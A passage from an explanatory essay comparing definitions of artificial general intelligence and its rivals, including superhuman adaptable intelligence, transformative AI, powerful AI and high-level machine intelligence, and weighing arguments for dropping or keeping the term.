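Another of the paper's arguments uses Rice's theorem from computer science. Under this theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar infers that no program can reliably certify AGI, and that an AI therefore can't improve itself by a process that depends on certifying its successors. But a company needs good evidence about one system, not a method that works for every possible system. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, a tester could in principle run the system on all of them. An AI could also keep building successors with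 better scores without ever proving that one of them was AGI.

### What is superhuman adaptable intelligence?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue for specialised AI, want researchers to replace the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. They define SAI as intelligence that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

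They sort SAI and its rival definitions by which tasks count and by whether a system must already be able to do those tasks or only be able to learn them. The table uses their categories to sort several definitions.

| Which tasks count? | Can already do them | Can learn to do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | General intelligence as Hassabis describes it |
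| Anything important | – | SAI |
| Anything humans can do | Hassabis's description of AGI | The ARC Prize Foundation's definition |
| Important things humans can do | OpenAI's Charter | – |

Hassabis appears twice in the table because he has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", but has also said that brains are general because they could in theory learn anything computable. He isn't necessarily being inconsistent, since a machine could have both abilities. The weak sense of AGI doesn't fit any of the rows, because a system can handle many kinds of task without handling everything that any one row covers.

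Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They argue that definitions covering everything computable are infeasible, and that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because humans aren't general. They also say that definitions based on what a system can already do are hard to assess, because testers would have to keep adding tasks forever.

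Their table of failed definitions includes OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" twice. In one row they credit the wording to Morris and colleagues and call it inconsistent, and in another they credit it to OpenAI and say that nobody can assess it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) confirm in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and add that Morris and colleagues reject definitions based on economic value alone.

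The test of consistency is mostly about the name, since a definition based on human abilities would pass if it didn't use the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field. Researchers who believe that humans are general may aim only to imitate them, and miss useful things that people can't do.

SAI has difficulties with the other two tests. No machine can learn to beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, because a careful player never loses. So it isn't strictly feasible to exceed humans at every task, though one could easily make an exception for tasks that people already do perfectly. Measuring the speed of learning is harder. Testers still have to decide what the system should learn, which brings back the endless list of tasks. They also have to decide what counts as fast, since one system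 might learn a job in an hour from a million examples and another in a week from ten.

### Which tasks are important?

Goldfeder and colleagues describe SAI in two ways. In their abstract, it must be able to surpass people at "anything important that we can do". Their full definition covers every human task and uses "utility" only to decide which tasks that humans can't do should also count. They say they haven't yet defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards but leave the choice to others because they don't think their argument depends on it.

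The choice affects which systems qualify. Parents earn no wage for looking after their own children, so a standard based on pay would exclude this work, while one based on what people say matters might rank it near the top. "Important" is therefore at least as vague as "economically valuable", which specifies a kind of value. In Majumdar's terms, Goldfeder and colleagues have not defined the task distribution. That may not matter much to a laboratory, which can choose an obviously useful task and try to build a system that learns it quickly. But if a company announced that it had built SAI, people could dispute the claim as they dispute claims about AGI.

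### Bennett's artificial scientist

In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) keeps the term AGI but defines it as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would prioritize what to investigate, and plan and carry out useful experiments. It would need motives, an understanding of cause and effect, and a sense of when to stop exploring and use what it had learned.

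In Bennett's terms, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more besides. This rule is clear but often can't rank two systems. A chemist and an astronomer each have skills the other lacks, so neither is more adaptable. A machine that could do 999 of a chemist's 1,000 tasks and ten thousand others would not be more adaptable than the chemist either. Bennett complains that human-level definitions are hard to quantify because there are so many ways to do it. His own definition has a similar problem, since he doesn't specify which scientist he means.

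Bennett also argues that intelligence can't belong to software alone, because a program's success depends on its hardware and its surroundings, including the person who judges the result. A chess program that wins on a fast computer may run out of time on a slow one. For this reason, he considers the Legg-Hutter and Chollet measures highly subjective. Majumdar's notation partly addresses this problem by including the resources and the scoring method.

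*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) avoids choosing a definition of AGI. It argues that AI needs to become better at adapting, regardless of which kind of AGI people want, so researchers should work on adaptation next. This could be good advice for a laboratory, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system is AGI.

### What do other names fix and leave open?

Some writers avoid the term AGI. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He intended the term to include more than AGI or superintelligence. For example, a program that could only design fusion reactors might qualify if it made energy extremely cheap.

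Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, admits that most people misunderstand the definition. They think of the "fourth industrial revolution" that business writers talk about, which is usually a much smaller change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death or the world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of AI surveillance, which might permanently help authoritarian governments suppress dissent but would still fall far short of an industrial revolution.

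Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In his 2024 essay, quoted in *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*, he calls AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage". *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition of powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work alone for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

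Amodei's definition of powerful AI is far more detailed than most definitions of AGI, and it sets a much higher standard than matching one ordinary adult. He names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing among the relevant fields, but leaves the list open. He also doesn't say whether a system would qualify if it lacked one of the other properties, such as speed. The number of copies that can run depends on how many chips the owner has, so the same model could be powerful AI at a large company and not at a small one.

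"High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) is the AI Impacts term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the 2019 survey used both this definition and a lower standard with the same initials. One group answered questions modelled on the 2016 survey and got its definition. Others got the newer one, which compares machines with the typical person paid to do a task in 2019. Specifying the year is useful because it stops the standard from rising as workers improve. But the newer definition lets machines meet the standard "collectively", so a large collection of narrow programs could count.

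*Unsocial Intelligence* also mentions "artificial capable intelligence", a term from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Their test is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The result is easy to check, but a program might pass by making a few lucky bets, and a robot that excels only at nursing would fail.

| Term | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
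| Transformative AI | The size of the effect on the world | What the system can do, and how soon anyone could tell |
| Powerful AI | Skill, independence, speed and number of copies | Which further fields count, and whether every property is necessary |
| High-level machine intelligence | A comparison with human workers | Whether one system must do everything, and which definition applies |
| Artificial capable intelligence | An amount of money to earn | Whether the system can do anything else |

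These terms are not interchangeable, so a writer who replaces "AGI" with one of them is usually writing about something different. A machine that could do whatever one ordinary adult can, but cost $1 million an hour to run, would be AGI in the human-level sense. It would not be powerful AI, because it would be less capable than a Nobel Prize winner, and it would not be high-level machine intelligence in the usual sense, because people would be cheaper. It would probably not transform the world either, unless it became much cheaper.

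### The case for dropping AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They think that researchers should not organise their field around any single goal of this kind. They describe six problems that they say talk of AGI makes worse:

- People think they agree because they use the same word for different goals.
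- Researchers make claims that are too vague for an experiment to refute.
- Choices about what is valuable look like purely technical decisions.
- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers pursue.
- Developers put off deciding what a tool is for, because it is supposed to be able to do anything.
- The people whom AI would affect, and experts in other subjects, have little say.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend choosing specific goals, pursuing many of them at once and involving more people in the choice. They warn that when a goal is vague, developers can interpret it however suits them, while outsiders assume a system does something it doesn't. They compare putting off decisions about a tool's purpose to technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. If a company advertises a system for every purpose, nobody knows which conditions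 to treat as normal when testing it.

Their examples show that these problems are common in AI research, but not how much the idea of AGI is to blame. Researchers also chase high scores on tests of narrow systems, and university laboratories would have less computing power than large companies even if nobody talked about AGI. The first problem on the list is most clearly connected to the word "AGI", since OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract with terms that depended on AGI and then disagreed about how close AGI was.

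An alternative is to keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Morris and colleagues have partly done this, and that some version of AGI might avoid all six problems. They still want to drop the goal, partly because people usually adopt it to give the whole field a single vision rather than many specific goals. They also argue that no definition can remove the word's associations, and that however careful researchers are, other people can use utopian or frightening ideas about AGI to ask for more power and money.

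If the field does want a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is at least as vague as AGI, and almost any company would say that it already does so. They answer that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. This is true of particular products. A hospital can measure whether a scanner helps doctors find more tumours, but it can do so because the scanner has a specific purpose, not because of the general aim of benefiting people.

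### Is some word still necessary?

In *Response to Blake Richards*, written three years earlier, Byrnes argues for keeping a word for such systems. Humans live on every continent, have walked on the moon and have invented computers and nuclear weapons. Byrnes wants to discuss what would happen if machines could do all of that, and says "we need some term—any term" for such machines. He doesn't insist on AGI, and jokes that readers who dislike it can use a browser extension to replace the word.

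Byrnes finds faults in the other terms too. "Human-level" machines might think a thousand times faster than people and have no sense of smell. "Transformative AI" describes effects, not what kind of system causes them. When he says "high-level machine intelligence", nobody knows what he means. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested reading "general intelligence" as short for "Significantly More Generally Applicable Intelligence", a phrase Byrnes wishes were catchier.

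Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept that people need a name for these machines and still object to making them the goal of research. Doctors need the word "pandemic" even though they don't want pandemics to happen. People who hope no company ever builds such a machine also need a word for it.

People may disagree about whether "AGI" is a good name. Byrnes found in 2022 that most people understood the term roughly as he did. That is harder to believe now that some people use it for existing chatbots and others for machines that could run civilisation. But a new name might not help for long, since people misunderstood "transformative AI" even with the definition in front of them.

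Byrnes admits there is no sharp line between ordinary AI and AGI but says some future systems would clearly be AGI. That is enough for discussing what to do if someone builds such a system, though it would not have helped OpenAI and Microsoft decide when a licence ended.
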